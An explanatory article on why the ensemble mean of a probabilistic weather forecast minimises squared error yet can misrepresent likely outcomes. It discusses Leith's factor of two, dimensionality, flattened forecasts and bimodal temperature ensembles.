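# Why a good probabilistic forecast need not have the smallest error

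## What are a probabilistic forecast and an ensemble?

A probabilistic forecast gives the possible outcomes of an event and their probabilities, while an ordinary forecast gives one value. Weather services, economists and electricity companies all use probabilistic forecasts, but meteorologists developed much of the theory for judging them. They usually make these forecasts with an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time and place, each a complete scenario. The average of the scenarios typically has a small error but can still be a poor description of what will happen.

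A storm in the western Atlantic in September 2025 shows how. On 26 September, before the storm had a well-defined centre, a forecast office of the National Weather Service (2025) described two scenarios. Landfall in the southeastern United States was more likely if the system organised early or grew strong. If it developed slowly, nearby Hurricane Humberto could turn it out to sea. Norcross, in *Does potential Tropical Storm Imelda make landfall in the Southeast*, reported that computer models were producing both outcomes. Two days later the National Hurricane Center noted that the storm had stayed south of a "track bifurcation point", a fork in its possible paths that ensemble forecasts had shown the day before. The storm became Imelda and turned sharply out into the Atlantic, according to FOX Weather's *How powerful Hurricane Humberto helped steer Imelda away from US landfall*.

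Suppose half of a storm's forecast tracks end on the South Carolina coast and half end 1,000 kilometres out at sea. The average position is 500 kilometres offshore, where no track ends. A Charleston resident who saw only that average would conclude that the storm was going to miss, and wouldn't know that it had an even chance of making landfall.

### The basic terms, on one cold night

Suppose a fruit grower wants to know on Wednesday night how cold the orchard will get on Saturday night. A point forecast is a single value, such as 2 °C. The lead time, or the time between making the forecast and the night it is for, is three days. A predictive distribution assigns probabilities to all the temperatures that the night might bring, so the grower can use it to find the chance that the temperature will fall below any given value. For example, it might give a 20% chance of frost.

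An ensemble is a set of forecasts, called members, that approximates the predictive distribution. Suppose a weather model, run five times from slightly different starting points, produces minimum temperatures of −1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 °C. The ensemble mean is the average of these five members, 2 °C. One member in five is below freezing, so the ensemble probability of frost is 20%. Counting the same way gives a 40% probability of a minimum below 1.5 °C and a 100% probability of one below 6 °C. Repeating the count at every threshold produces a rough, stepped version of the full distribution.

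Spread measures how far the members lie from their mean. Here the distances are 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3 degrees. Their squares average 4, so the spread is the square root of 4, or 2 degrees. To average spread over many forecasts, meteorologists average the squared spreads and then take the square root. Two nights with spreads of 2 and 4 degrees therefore have an average spread of about 3.2 degrees, the square root of 10.

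On Saturday night the thermometer in the orchard reads 3 °C. That is as close to the true temperature as anyone can get, since thermometers have errors. Most of the globe has no thermometers, so forecasters there check their forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather that blends the available measurements with a model.

The ensemble mean missed by one degree. Judging a forecasting system takes many nights, and the usual summary of the errors is the root-mean-square error (RMSE). If the errors on four nights are 1, 1, 3 and 5 degrees, their squares average 9, so the RMSE is 3 degrees. The plain average of the errors is 2.5 degrees. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives the 5-degree miss extra weight, which strongly affects which single number does best as a forecast.

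Climatology is the long-run distribution of outcomes at a place and time of year. If frost has come to this orchard on one such night in ten over the past thirty years, anyone can forecast a 10% chance without knowing anything about tonight's weather. The ensemble's 20% departs from that baseline. Leutbecher and Palmer (2007), in *Ensemble Forecasting*, a review from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), say that a predictive distribution holds useful information as long as it differs from the climatological one. But the difference also has to be right, since a bad model can make an ensemble differ from climatology too.

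### Why forecasters run the model many times

A weather model starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere and uses the equations of physics to step it forward in time. The estimate is always slightly wrong, and small differences in the starting state grow because the atmosphere is chaotic.

Leutbecher and Palmer measured how fast small errors in the starting state grow, using a method from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. They compared pairs of ECMWF forecasts for the same moment that had started 12 hours apart. When the newer forecast starts, the older one already differs from it slightly, and this difference stands in for an error in the starting state. They compared roughly the height of a pressure surface about five kilometres up, which shows the large-scale flow. In one pair from February 2006, the two maps looked nearly identical at the start, differed markedly after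 a week, and barely resembled each other after two weeks. Over 180 cases from that winter, the difference at first doubled about every two days. Growth had almost stopped after about 20 days, because by then the two forecasts were nearly as far apart as two states of the atmosphere picked at random from climatology.

The model is imperfect too. It divides the atmosphere into grid boxes and can only approximate processes smaller than a box, such as the rising air in a cumulus cloud. In June 2012, most models forecast that Tropical Storm Debby would turn west towards southern Texas, but it moved northeast towards Florida. The Weather Prediction Center's *Tropical Storm Debby* attributes the error to the models unrealistically coupling the storm to an area of low pressure high over the western Gulf of Mexico. Starting runs from many different states offers little protection against a fault they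 share.

Leutbecher and Palmer compared actual forecast errors with the gap between their paired forecasts, and concluded that growth of the starting error appears to account for a large fraction of a typical error. They cautioned that the 12-hour gaps may not resemble real starting errors, and that errors from the starting state and the model are hard to separate. Forecasters estimate the starting state by combining new observations with an earlier run of the same model, so a better model also improves the starting state.

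A forecaster could make a probabilistic forecast without an ensemble by running the model once and attaching the average error of past forecasts at that lead time. But predictability changes from day to day. The National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006) notes that uncertainty generally grows with lead time and also varies with the weather situation and the location. A fixed margin would be too wide under a settled high-pressure system and too narrow when a storm could take either of two very different tracks.

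In principle, Liouville's equation describes exactly how a probability distribution over starting states changes as the model runs. Leutbecher and Palmer point out that solving it is impractical even for a system with 100 variables, and the weather models of 2007 had between one million and a hundred million. Forecasters instead draw a number of plausible starting states, run the model from each, and treat the results as a sample from the distribution they cannot compute. This sampling is also imperfect, because nobody knows the exact distribution of errors in the starting state.

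Hurricane Dorian, which threatened Florida in 2019, shows what such a sample looks like. In *Factors Influencing the Track of Hurricane Dorian (2019) in the West Atlantic*, Hazelton, Alaka and colleagues ran a hurricane model 80 times from 27 August, when the storm lay just east of the Lesser Antilles. The tracks differed little for the first two days and began to separate around the third and fourth. By the seventh day, the storm was over Florida in some runs and still offshore in others. The real Dorian stalled over the Bahamas and turned north. Where the storm ended up in each run was only weakly related to its position in the first two days. It depended much more on the strength of a ridge of high pressure over the Atlantic, which steered the storm from the third day on.

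### ECMWF's ensemble in 2026

ECMWF serves a group of mostly European states and specialises in forecasts up to about two weeks ahead. Its main ensemble, which runs on a physics-based model, has 51 members. According to *Medium Range Ensemble*, a page in ECMWF's user guide, 50 members are perturbed, meaning that ECMWF makes small changes to their starting state and to the way the model represents physical processes. The remaining member, the control forecast, starts from the best estimate of the present state and runs without those changes. All 51 use grid boxes about 9 kilometres across and 137 vertical levels. The ensemble runs four times a day. The runs that start at midnight and noon UTC extend to 15 days, and the other two extend to six.

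Until recently ECMWF also issued a separate single forecast, HRES, which many users treated as the main one. HRES had come to duplicate the control, and ECMWF (2026) removed the duplication in the version of its system that went live on 12 May 2026. In its user guide, ECMWF now warns readers not to treat the control as a definitive forecast and calls it an equally valid member of the ensemble. This is in some tension with its report in the same guide that each perturbed member is less skilful than the control over many forecasts, although a perturbed member may be better on any single day.

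An ensemble's probabilities come from counting its members. If 34 of the 51 members predict more than 1 millimetre of rain in London in the next five days, the forecast probability is 34/51, or about 67%. Every member counts equally, including the control.

A 51-member ensemble is a small sample for some purposes. If an event has a true probability of 1% and the members are independent draws from the true distribution, there is about a 60% chance (0.99^51) that no member contains the event. A count of zero is therefore weak evidence that an event cannot happen, which matters because floods and destructive winds are often low-probability events. Counts in the middle of the range are noisy too. When the true probability is 50%, the ensemble's estimate is typically off by about 7 percentage points through chance alone.

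### Three kinds of goodness

Whether an ensemble like this is good depends on what one wants from it. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three meanings of "good". Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment, quality is the match between forecasts and the observations that follow, and value is the benefit decision makers gain from using the forecasts.

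A forecast can do well on one of the three and badly on the others, as in the fruit grower's case. Suppose that heating the orchard for a night costs 1,000 euros and that a frost without heating destroys 10,000 euros' worth of blossom. With a 20% chance of frost, leaving the heaters off loses 2,000 euros on average, so the grower should heat. A grower who receives only the point forecast of 2 °C expects no frost and leaves them off. That forecast had a respectable error of one degree but little value for this decision. It was also inconsistent if the forecaster privately thought there was a 20% chance of frost.

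Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes Murphy, who called leaving the uncertainty out of a forecast "an extreme form of inconsistency" that generally brings the largest possible loss of quality and value. The loss of value depends on the user. A neighbour whose crop survives down to −5 °C would leave the heaters off under either forecast and loses nothing by hearing only "2 °C". The loss falls on people whose decisions depend on the less likely outcomes, and a forecaster who publishes one number for everybody cannot know who they are.

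Consistency means that a forecast matches the forecaster's own judgment, so it is hard to apply to a computer, which has none. The nearest equivalent is whether the published forecast keeps the information in the ensemble. A weather app that reduces 51 members to one temperature does not, however well the underlying model performs.

RMSE measures only part of a forecast's quality. Another part is reliability, which means that events with a forecast probability of 20%, for example, happen about one time in five. The RMSE of the ensemble mean cannot show whether a forecast is reliable. If the orchard's five members were replaced with five copies of 2 °C, the ensemble mean would stay the same, and so would its error on every possible night, but the probability of frost would drop from 20% to zero.

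## Why does the average of the ensemble have the smallest error?

Suppose the orchard's five ensemble members give the correct probabilities for Saturday night, so the minimum temperature will be −1, 1, 2, 3 or 5 °C, each with a 20% chance. A forecaster must publish one number and wants the smallest average squared error. Publishing 3 °C gives squared errors of 16, 4, 1, 0 and 4, which average 5. Publishing 0 °C gives an average of 8. Publishing the ensemble mean, 2 °C, gives an average of 4, and no other number does better.

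A short calculation shows why. Call the outcome Y, its mean m, its variance V (the square of its standard deviation) and the published number a. The error, Y − a, is the sum of Y − m and m − a. Its square is

(Y − a)² = (Y − m)² + 2(Y − m)(m − a) + (m − a)²

Averaging over all the possible outcomes turns the first term into V, by the definition of variance. The middle term averages to zero, because outcomes above the mean balance outcomes below it. The last term is the same for every outcome. This leaves

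expected squared error = V + (m − a)²

The forecaster controls only a, so the best choice is a = m. In the orchard V is 4, so publishing 3 °C gives an expected squared error of 4 + 1 = 5, and publishing 0 °C gives 4 + 4 = 8. The mean has the smallest expected squared error whatever the shape of the distribution, even if it is lopsided or consists of two separate groups of outcomes.

Both m and V depend on what the forecaster knows. Tippett (2010) states in *Constructing Probability Forecasts* that the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the expected value of the outcome given the available information. With no information about this week's weather, that forecast is the climatological mean, and V is the climatological variance. Useful information shifts m from day to day and makes V smaller.

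### Absolute error favours the median

The mean has the smallest error because the calculation squares the errors. Suppose five rainfall totals are equally likely: 0, 0, 1, 4 and 20 millimetres. Their mean is 5 and their median, the middle value, is 1. Forecasting 5 gives an average squared error of 58.4, while forecasting 1 gives 74.4. But if the forecaster averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them, the median does better, with an average error of 4.8 millimetres against 6 for the mean.

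Raising a forecast slightly moves it away from every outcome below it and, by the same amount, towards every outcome above it. This lowers the average absolute error as long as more than half the probability lies above the forecast, so that error is smallest at the median. Squaring the errors gives the 20-millimetre downpour much more weight, which raises the best forecast from the median to the mean.

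Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how misleading an error measure can be when it doesn't match the forecast. He simulated 100,000 daily values of an asset that was usually worth little and occasionally a great deal. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew the process that generated the values and published the true mean for each day. The "pessimist" published 0.05 every day. The statistician had the smaller average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had the slightly smaller average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The statistician did worse on absolute error because the median minimizes it, and in this simulation the median is less than half the mean. A forecaster who published the median each day would have had an average absolute error of 0.86.

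Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance which error measure will be used, or asking them for a specific feature of their distribution, such as the mean, and scoring it with a measure that suits that feature. Meteorologists mostly use squared error. Of the 63 papers he counted in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* that summarised forecasts by an average error, 58 used squared error or its square root.

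### Leith's factor of two

An ensemble has a limited number of members, so their average only approximates the mean of the predictive distribution. Leith (1974) worked out how much that average improves on a single forecast. The result is simplest for a perfect ensemble, in which the truth and all the members are independent draws from the same distribution, with mean m and variance V.

The error of one member X, measured against the truth T, is X − T = (X − m) − (T − m). Each of the two parts has an average square of V, and their product averages to zero because the draws are independent. The member's expected squared error is therefore 2V, with one V from the uncertainty in the truth and the other from the randomness of the member itself.

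Averaging n members reduces the variance of the forecast from V to V/n but does not reduce the uncertainty of the truth. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is therefore V + V/n, or V(1 + 1/n). The table gives the results for a standard deviation of 2 degrees, so V is 4.

| Members averaged | Expected squared error | RMSE (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 2.45 |
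| 5 | 4.80 | 2.19 |
| 10 | 4.40 | 2.10 |
| 50 | 4.08 | 2.02 |
| No limit | 4.00 | 2.00 |

With many members, the squared error of the mean is half that of a single member, so its RMSE is smaller by a factor of the square root of 2, or about 29% lower.

Stephenson and Doblas-Reyes (2000), in *Statistical methods for interpreting Monte Carlo ensemble forecasts*, checked this against an ECMWF ensemble of 51 forecasts over Europe and the Atlantic in December 1997. After the first day, the scatter of the members made up about half of their average squared error, which is Leith's value, and the error of the mean made up the rest. The check used only one ensemble, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

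Most of the gain comes from the first few members. Du, Mullen and Sanders (1997), in *Short-Range Ensemble Forecasting of Quantitative Precipitation*, ran a regional model 25 times for a storm that crossed the United States from Texas to the Great Lakes in December 1987. Averaging eight to ten members gave nearly 90% of the reduction in the RMSE of rainfall, close to the 85% to 88% that the formula predicts. Doubling the model's resolution improved the forecasts less than using the ensemble did. A weather service that only wanted a smaller RMSE could stop at about ten members. The other forty members of a fifty-member ensemble help in estimating the probabilities of less common events.

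Leith's result also explains why ECMWF can call the control an equally valid member and still report that each perturbed member is less skilful than the control. Palmer, Buizza and colleagues point out in *Ensemble prediction* that the control stays close to the ensemble mean in the first days of a forecast. During that time, even in a perfect ensemble, the control's squared error is close to V, while that of a perturbed member is close to 2V.

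### Ensembles that are not perfect

Real ensembles have biases and the wrong amount of spread, but part of the result still holds for any set of forecasts. The squared error of the ensemble mean can never exceed the average of the members' squared errors. *Ensemble averaging and mean squared error*, by Jonathan Rougier, proves this in a few lines. At any one place, the error of the ensemble mean is the average of the members' errors, and the square of an average can never exceed the average of the squares, which is a case of Jensen's inequality. The result also holds when the squared errors are added up over many places.

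The orchard's thermometer read 3 °C, so the five members had errors of −4, −2, −1, 0 and 2 degrees. Their squares average 5, while the mean missed by one degree and has a squared error of 1. The difference, 4, is the square of the spread. This holds for every ensemble and every outcome:

average squared error of the members = squared error of the mean + squared spread

Rougier derives only a weaker bound for the RMSE and describes the full inequality as likely but not certain. The full inequality always holds, because the RMSE over a set of places behaves like the length of an arrow, and the average of several arrows is never longer than the average of their lengths.

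However, the ensemble mean can do better than the average member and still do worse than most members. If two members are exactly right and a third is 9 degrees too warm, the mean is 3 degrees too warm, and two of the three members have a smaller error. Rougier notes that the errors of a set of models are usually skewed in this way, with a few very large ones, so the typical member can do better than the average error suggests.

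### Scoring a whole map at once

In climate science, the mean of several models often has a smaller error than every individual model, which Jensen's inequality cannot explain. Rougier's example is a comparison of 42 climate models in a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. For many variables, such as temperature or rainfall, the average of all the models was closer to the observations than any single model was.

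The more independent quantities a score combines, the less likely a single ensemble member is to beat the control. Palmer and colleagues calculated the chance that a randomly chosen member of a perfect ensemble lies closer to the truth than the control does, early in the forecast when the control and the mean nearly coincide. The chance is 35% for a single normally distributed temperature, 28% for two independent quantities, 7% for ten and about one in a million for a hundred. A member that happens to be accurate over London is not especially likely to be accurate over Washington too. Over a large enough area, its larger and smaller errors average out, and its squared error settles near 2V while that of the mean settles near V.

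Bo Christiansen's *Ensemble Averaging and the Curse of Dimensionality* (2018) explains this geometrically. Each map is a point in a space with one dimension for every independent quantity. If the truth and the ensemble members are independent draws from one distribution, and there are many dimensions, they all lie at nearly the same distance from its centre, in nearly perpendicular directions. The ensemble mean lies close to the centre, so the mean, the truth and any one member form nearly a right triangle with two equal sides. The distance from the member to the truth is the long side, which by Pythagoras is about the square root of 2 times the distance from the mean to the truth. Leith's factor is an average over many forecasts, but with many dimensions it holds approximately for each member on each occasion.

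A map has far fewer independent quantities than grid points, because neighbouring places tend to be warm or wet together. Christiansen (2021), in *The blessing of dimensionality for the analysis of climate data*, estimates that typical climate data behave as if they had 25 to 100 dimensions. He compared 66 daily rainfall maps for June, treating each day as an ensemble member. Two maps differed by 6.2 millimetres a day on average, and a map differed from the average of all 66 by 4.3. The ratio of these distances must be near the square root of 2 in any number of dimensions, so the better evidence is how little the distances varied. Distances between pairs of maps had a standard deviation of only 0.47 millimetres. For northern Europe alone it was 2.32, which fits the idea that smaller regions have fewer dimensions, so a single member can more easily beat the average by luck.

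The climate scientist James Annan disagrees with Christiansen about climate models. In *because the stakes are so low* (2018), a post on julesandjames, the blog he shares with his colleague Julia Hargreaves, he puts the effective dimension of the ensemble of climate models at about 3 to 11. He also objects that Christiansen's argument requires a perfect ensemble, and climate models don't form one. With five dimensions, Palmer's calculation gives each member a 16% chance of being closer to the truth than the mean, so six or seven of 42 models should be closer. In that case, the right triangle cannot be the whole reason why the mean has a smaller error than all of them. Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*, find that the chance also depends strongly on the width of the ensemble. If the models scatter more widely than the truth does, few of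 them will be closer to the truth than the mean is.

Christiansen (2020), in *The Blessings of high Dimensionality*, partly addresses the objection that the argument assumes a perfect ensemble. The paper allows the whole ensemble to have a shared bias and gives the truth and the models different variances. The expected squared error of a member is then the squared bias plus both variances. For the mean, the variance of the models is divided by the number of models, and the other two terms stay the same. With a bias of 1 degree, standard deviations of 2 degrees for both the truth and the models, and 50 members, the RMSE is 3.00 degrees for a member and 2.25 degrees for the mean. The mean's error is 25% smaller, somewhat less of an advantage than in a perfect ensemble.

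Rougier explains this with a statistical model in which each climate model has its own overall bias plus independent errors at each place. Averaging the models removes most of the local errors. The average then has the smallest error if there are many models and every bias is smaller than the typical local error. The biases don't need to cancel, and Rougier thinks it implausible that they would, because climate models share many faults. If 42 models are all 1 degree too warm and have local errors of 2 degrees, each has a squared error of about 5, compared with about 1.1 for their average.

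He tested this by simulating 42 models scored over only 22 regions. When the biases met his condition, the mean had a smaller error than every model in at least 94% of the trials. When he made the biases much larger, some models did better than the mean, though it still did better than most. In *Comment on "Ensemble Averaging and the Curse of Dimensionality"*, Rougier (2018) offers the condition as an alternative to Christiansen's account and suggests it would hold if scientists tune their models more closely to overall averages than to local detail.

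Rougier assumes that the local errors of different models are independent. This is doubtful, because all the errors are measured against the same truth and so share whatever part of it is unpredictable. Christiansen cites several studies in which the errors of different climate models had correlations of about one half, the value expected if the truth behaves like one more model. Rougier therefore overestimates the mean's advantage. His condition for the mean to beat every model still holds, because the shared part adds the same amount to all the squared errors.

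### Lowering the error by flattening the forecast

Leith attributed much of the improvement from averaging to filtering. The average damps small-scale features that the forecast probably got wrong and keeps the more predictable large-scale ones. A forecaster can get some of the same benefit by filtering a single forecast.

Suppose temperatures depart from normal with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, so their variance V is 16. The departures in a forecast for next week have the same variance, and their correlation with the real ones is 0.5. The expected squared error is the variance of the forecast, plus the variance of the truth, minus twice their covariance. That is V + V − 2 × 0.5V, or V, the same error as predicting normal temperatures every day.

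Halving every departure turns a forecast of 8 degrees above normal into one of 4 degrees above. The variance of the forecast and the covariance both fall to 0.25V, so the expected squared error is 0.25V + V − 0.5V, or 0.75V. The RMSE drops from 4 degrees to about 3.5. Halving is the best simple rescaling because, by Tippett's regression formulas, the best multiplier in this case equals the correlation. The remaining squared error is V × (1 − correlation²).

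The flattened forecast contains no new information, since doubling its departures recovers the original, and its correlation with the truth is still 0.5. But it almost never predicts extremes. If the departures follow a normal distribution, temperatures reach 8 degrees above normal on about one day in 44. The original forecast predicts such temperatures equally often, while the flattened one does so about once in 32,000 days.

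Suppose a storm will drop 10 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, each equally likely. A forecast that chooses the wrong town has a squared error of 100 in each town. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, as Rougier explains, because a forecast of no rain would have missed in only one town. A forecast that picks a town at random is right half the time, so its expected total squared error is 100. Predicting 5 millimetres in both towns always gives a total of 50, even though that outcome will not happen. The random forecast's expected error is twice as large, which is Leith's factor of two.

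Du and colleagues found that averaging lowered the RMSE of the rainfall forecasts for the storm they studied. But because averaging smooths the map, they also found that it could worsen scores that measure whether a forecast puts the right amount of rain over the right area.

At long enough range, the ensemble average flattens into a forecast of normal weather every day. A single forecast that looks too far ahead to have any correlation with the truth has a squared error of 2V, where V is the climatological variance. Du and colleagues give this as the level at which forecast errors stop growing. The climatological mean has a squared error of V. Annan granted in the comments on an earlier post at julesandjames that this makes the climatological mean the best long-range forecast by RMSE, and added that no real weather map ever looks like it.

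Each member of a perfect ensemble, unlike the mean, varies as much as the real weather, so its RMSE is about 41% larger than that of the mean. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2021), in *Forecast verification*, give the general formula, in which a member's expected squared error is the variance of the truth, plus the squared bias, plus the variance of the ensemble. With no bias and a true standard deviation of 2 degrees, a member's RMSE is 2.83 degrees if the ensemble has the correct spread of 2 degrees. It falls to 2.24 degrees if the spread is only 1 degree, and to 2 degrees if all the members are identical, so choosing an ensemble by its members' errors would mean choosing the one with no spread.

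Palmer and colleagues tried a milder version of this with ECMWF's ensemble. For 29 forecasts in April and May 2005, they shrank the perturbations to the starting states by 30% to 50%. The individual members became more accurate on average, but the ensemble became worse at distinguishing occasions when temperatures would be above normal from occasions when they would not.

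## When is the average an outcome that cannot happen?

Suppose tomorrow's minimum temperature depends on whether a cold front arrives before dawn. It will be close to −5 °C if the front arrives and close to +5 °C if it doesn't. The two cases are equally likely, and in each the temperature follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 °C.

The mean of this predictive distribution is 0 °C. Forecasting the mean gives an expected squared error equal to the variance, which is 26. The scatter within each group contributes 1, and the 5 degrees between the mean and the centre of either group contribute 25. The RMSE is therefore about 5.1 degrees. A forecaster who instead predicts +5 °C, the centre of the warm group, has an average squared error of 1 when the front does not arrive and 101 when it does. These average 51, so the RMSE is 7.1 degrees.

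The mean has a much lower RMSE than the bet on +5 °C, but the temperature almost never comes near it. The temperature falls within 1 degree of 0 °C only when it lies at least 4 standard deviations from the centre of its group, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. The bet on +5 °C is within 1 degree of the actual temperature 34% of the time. The mean is almost always wrong by about 5 degrees, while the bet is either nearly right or wrong by about 10.

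Absolute error gives no better guidance here. The median, which minimises expected absolute error, is also 0 °C, and every forecast between about −3 and +3 °C has nearly the same expected absolute error, 5 degrees. A forecast of +5 °C has an expected absolute error of 5.4 degrees.

### Gaps in the set of possible outcomes

In this example 0 °C is very unlikely but still possible, because a normal distribution has a positive density at every temperature. Suppose instead that the front always brings a temperature between −6 and −4 °C, and its absence always means one between 4 and 6 °C. The set of possible outcomes, called the support, then consists of two separate pieces, so the distribution has disjoint support. The mean is still 0 °C and its RMSE is still about 5 degrees, but temperatures between −4 and 4 °C are now impossible.

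The average can be a possible outcome even when the outcomes fall into separate groups. If the front has a probability p of arriving, the mean is 5 − 10p, which falls in the gap between the groups only when p is between 10% and 90%. With a 5% chance of the front, the mean is 4.5 °C, an ordinary temperature for a night without one. A third group centred on 0 °C would also make the mean a likely outcome.

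Clear cases where the possible outcomes fall into separate ranges usually involve an event that either happens or doesn't. A street behind a levee stays dry if the levee holds and floods to, say, 2 metres if it fails. With a 10% chance of failure, the mean depth is 20 centimetres, so residents who prepare for the mean are preparing for a depth that can't occur.

Temperatures and pressures seldom have a true gap, meaning a range of impossible values between two groups of possible ones. Suppose the starting state changes gradually from one in which the front arrives by dawn to one in which it doesn't. If the model responds smoothly to its starting state, the forecast temperature also changes gradually and must pass through 0 °C. So few starting states may lead to 0 °C that no ensemble member begins from one. Real models aren't perfectly smooth, because they contain switches, such as rules that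 set off a shower once the air becomes unstable enough. Even so, the probability between the groups is more likely to be very low than zero.

### Two groups do not always make two peaks

Groups can also be so close together that the gap between them disappears. A normal curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its centre and upwards beyond that. If the centres of two equal groups are less than 2 standard deviations apart, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint, and the combined curve is highest there. If the centres are further apart, both curves bend upwards at the midpoint, and the combined curve dips there.

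Two equal groups with a standard deviation of 1 degree therefore have two peaks only when their centres are more than 2 degrees apart. With centres at −0.9 and +0.9, the mean is the most likely value, even though the outcomes come from two different situations. When the centres are 3 degrees apart, each peak is about 1.6 times as high as the dip between them, and at 4 degrees it is about 3.7 times as high. At 10 degrees, as in the example of the front, it is more than 100,000 times as high. Groups of unequal size have to be further apart before a second peak appears.

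### Averaging whole maps

A forecast usually covers a whole map, and the average of several maps can be unrealistic even when the distribution of forecast values at each place has only one peak. Suppose every ensemble member contains a storm with a central pressure 30 hectopascals (hPa) below its surroundings, and the members differ only in where they put it. Each storm has a bell-shaped profile with a standard deviation of 300 kilometres, and the position of its centre varies with a standard deviation of 400 kilometres both east–west and north–south.

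The squares of the widths add, so the low on the average map has a standard deviation of 500 kilometres. Its depth shrinks by the factor 300²/500², from 30 hPa to 10.8 hPa. It is shallower and broader than the storm in any member, and its steepest pressure gradient is only about a fifth as steep. Since wind speed is roughly proportional to the pressure gradient, a 20-metre-per-second gale that occurs in every member becomes a breeze of about 4 metres per second on the average map.

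At the middle of the region, the pressure is usually close to normal and is very low only when the storm passes nearby. Its distribution there has one peak, and the average, 10.8 hPa below the surroundings, could well occur, although the averaged map as a whole could not.

ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products* warns that a weak feature on a chart of the ensemble mean does not imply weak development in the members, or make the stormier outcomes less probable, since all the members are equally likely. In one example, a five-day forecast made on 10 June 2017, the members had depressions of varied shapes in different parts of the North Atlantic. Their pressures were below 990 hPa, while the innermost contour on the mean chart was 995 hPa. In an area west of Ireland, more than 75% of the members had winds of at least 10 metres per second, which the mean chart would not have suggested. The members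 agreed best on the pressure near the centre of the averaged depression, but the wind direction there was very uncertain because it depended on which side of that spot each member's low lay.

The result also depends on what the forecaster averages. If half the ensemble members have a southerly wind of 20 metres per second and the other half have a northerly wind of the same strength, the average wind vector is zero, but the average wind speed is 20 metres per second. Calculating the wind from the averaged pressure map would therefore give a calm that contradicts the average wind speed published beside it.

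ECMWF's *Medium Range Forecasting*, another part of its user guide, lists the reasons why meteorologists are wary of ensemble means:

- The average is not a physically consistent three-dimensional state of the atmosphere.
- It is worse at representing extreme weather.
- Its variables may not fit together, so the average cloud cover may not match the average rainfall.
- Its pressure gradients tend to weaken as the lead time grows, which misleads anyone who infers the wind from them.

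### Values that are possible only separately

A small model published by Lorenz in 1963 shows this kind of inconsistency exactly. It has three variables, which change according to the equations

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state circles around one of two lobes and switches between them at irregular intervals. Both x and y are mostly positive on one lobe and mostly negative on the other. Reversing the signs of both leaves the equations unchanged, so x and y each average zero in the long run, while z averages about 23.5. So the mean of a large ensemble eventually settles near x = 0, y = 0, z = 23.5.

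These three values never occur together, although each is common on its own. The variable x passes through zero every time the system changes lobes, and z often passes through 23.5. If x and y are both zero, the first two equations keep them at zero for ever, and the third makes z shrink towards zero. Running the equations backwards also keeps x and y at zero, so a state that circles the lobes can neither have come from that point nor reach it.

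Tapiador and Verdejo's *Single Member Selection in Ensemble Forecasting* uses an even simpler system, Ulam's map, in which each step replaces a single number x with 1 − 2x². The values range from −1 to 1 and cluster near the ends. They are within 0.1 of either end about 29% of the time and within 0.1 of zero about 6% of the time.

Tapiador and Verdejo started an ensemble from values within a hundred-millionth of 0.3. Small differences double at each step on average, so after roughly 27 steps the members have scattered over the whole range and their average stays near zero. Over 10,000 steps the average had a variance of 0.006, compared with 0.5 for the map itself. No starting value can produce a sequence that stays near zero like this, because a value near zero is always followed by one close to 1. For example, 0.1 leads to 0.98 and then to −0.92.

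Similar problems appeared in global rainfall maps from a seasonal forecast with nine members. The average of the members correlated well with a reconstruction of the real weather, but it badly underestimated the heaviest rain. High rainfall over the Pacific disappeared, and dry areas such as California became too wet. Moderate rain replaced much of both the light and the heavy rain.

Their remedy is to publish the one member with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread values. The evidence for it is thin, showing only that the chosen member was consistently closer to the best-performing member than to the worst in five 180-day runs with nine members each. They also argue that their method automatically picks the member with the smallest error, but this doesn't follow, because a member can have the right mixture of heavy and light rain and still put the rain in the wrong places.

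According to ECMWF, an ensemble member's performance in the first 12 hours has little bearing on its skill in the same area after 48 hours, so it is hard to pick the best member early. Relying on a single member, even a well-chosen one, would also discard the probabilities that the other members provide.

A less drastic option is to sort the members into groups with similar weather and show a real member from each. The maps remain realistic, and the size of each group gives a rough probability for its scenario. In a forecast from 19 May 2017, ECMWF sorted its 51 members into three groups for the fifth day and marked one representative member in each. *Assessing the Value of Clustering Convection‐Permitting Ensemble Forecasts* (Gainford, 2025) studies this approach for rainfall as an alternative to smoothed averages, which can hide important local differences.

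### How often do temperature forecasts split into two groups?

ECMWF recommends the ensemble mean mainly for variables such as temperature and pressure, because their distributions are usually fairly symmetric with a single peak. In *Bimodality in ensemble forecasts of 2 m temperature*, Bertossa, Hitchcock and colleagues (2021) checked how often temperature forecasts are bimodal (two-peaked). They used 50-member ECMWF forecasts of temperature 2 metres above the surface, started every Monday and Thursday from December 2015 to January 2021 and running 46 days ahead.

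Fifty random draws from a single bell curve often have accidental bumps, so counting peaks isn't enough to identify a bimodal forecast. Bertossa and colleagues placed a small bell curve on each ensemble member and added the curves to get a smooth distribution. They called a forecast bimodal only if this distribution had two peaks, at least five members lay on each side of the dip between them, and at least one peak was more than 1.18 times as high as the dip. They checked the test on thousands of artificial 50-member ensembles drawn from known distributions. When the true distribution had one peak, counting peaks alone wrongly identified the ensemble as bimodal about 20% of the time, compared with about 5% for the full test. The full test detected nearly every case in which two equal groups were more than 4 standard deviations apart, but was less reliable when they were 2 to 4 apart.

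Averaged over the globe, the test detected two peaks in 9.1% of forecasts for the first week, 10.2% for the second and third weeks, and 8.9% for the fourth and fifth. Since it would detect two peaks in about 5% by chance, even the highest rate suggests that only around one forecast in 18 really had them. That estimate is rough, because the test misses some weakly separated groups and can wrongly detect two peaks in a lopsided distribution.

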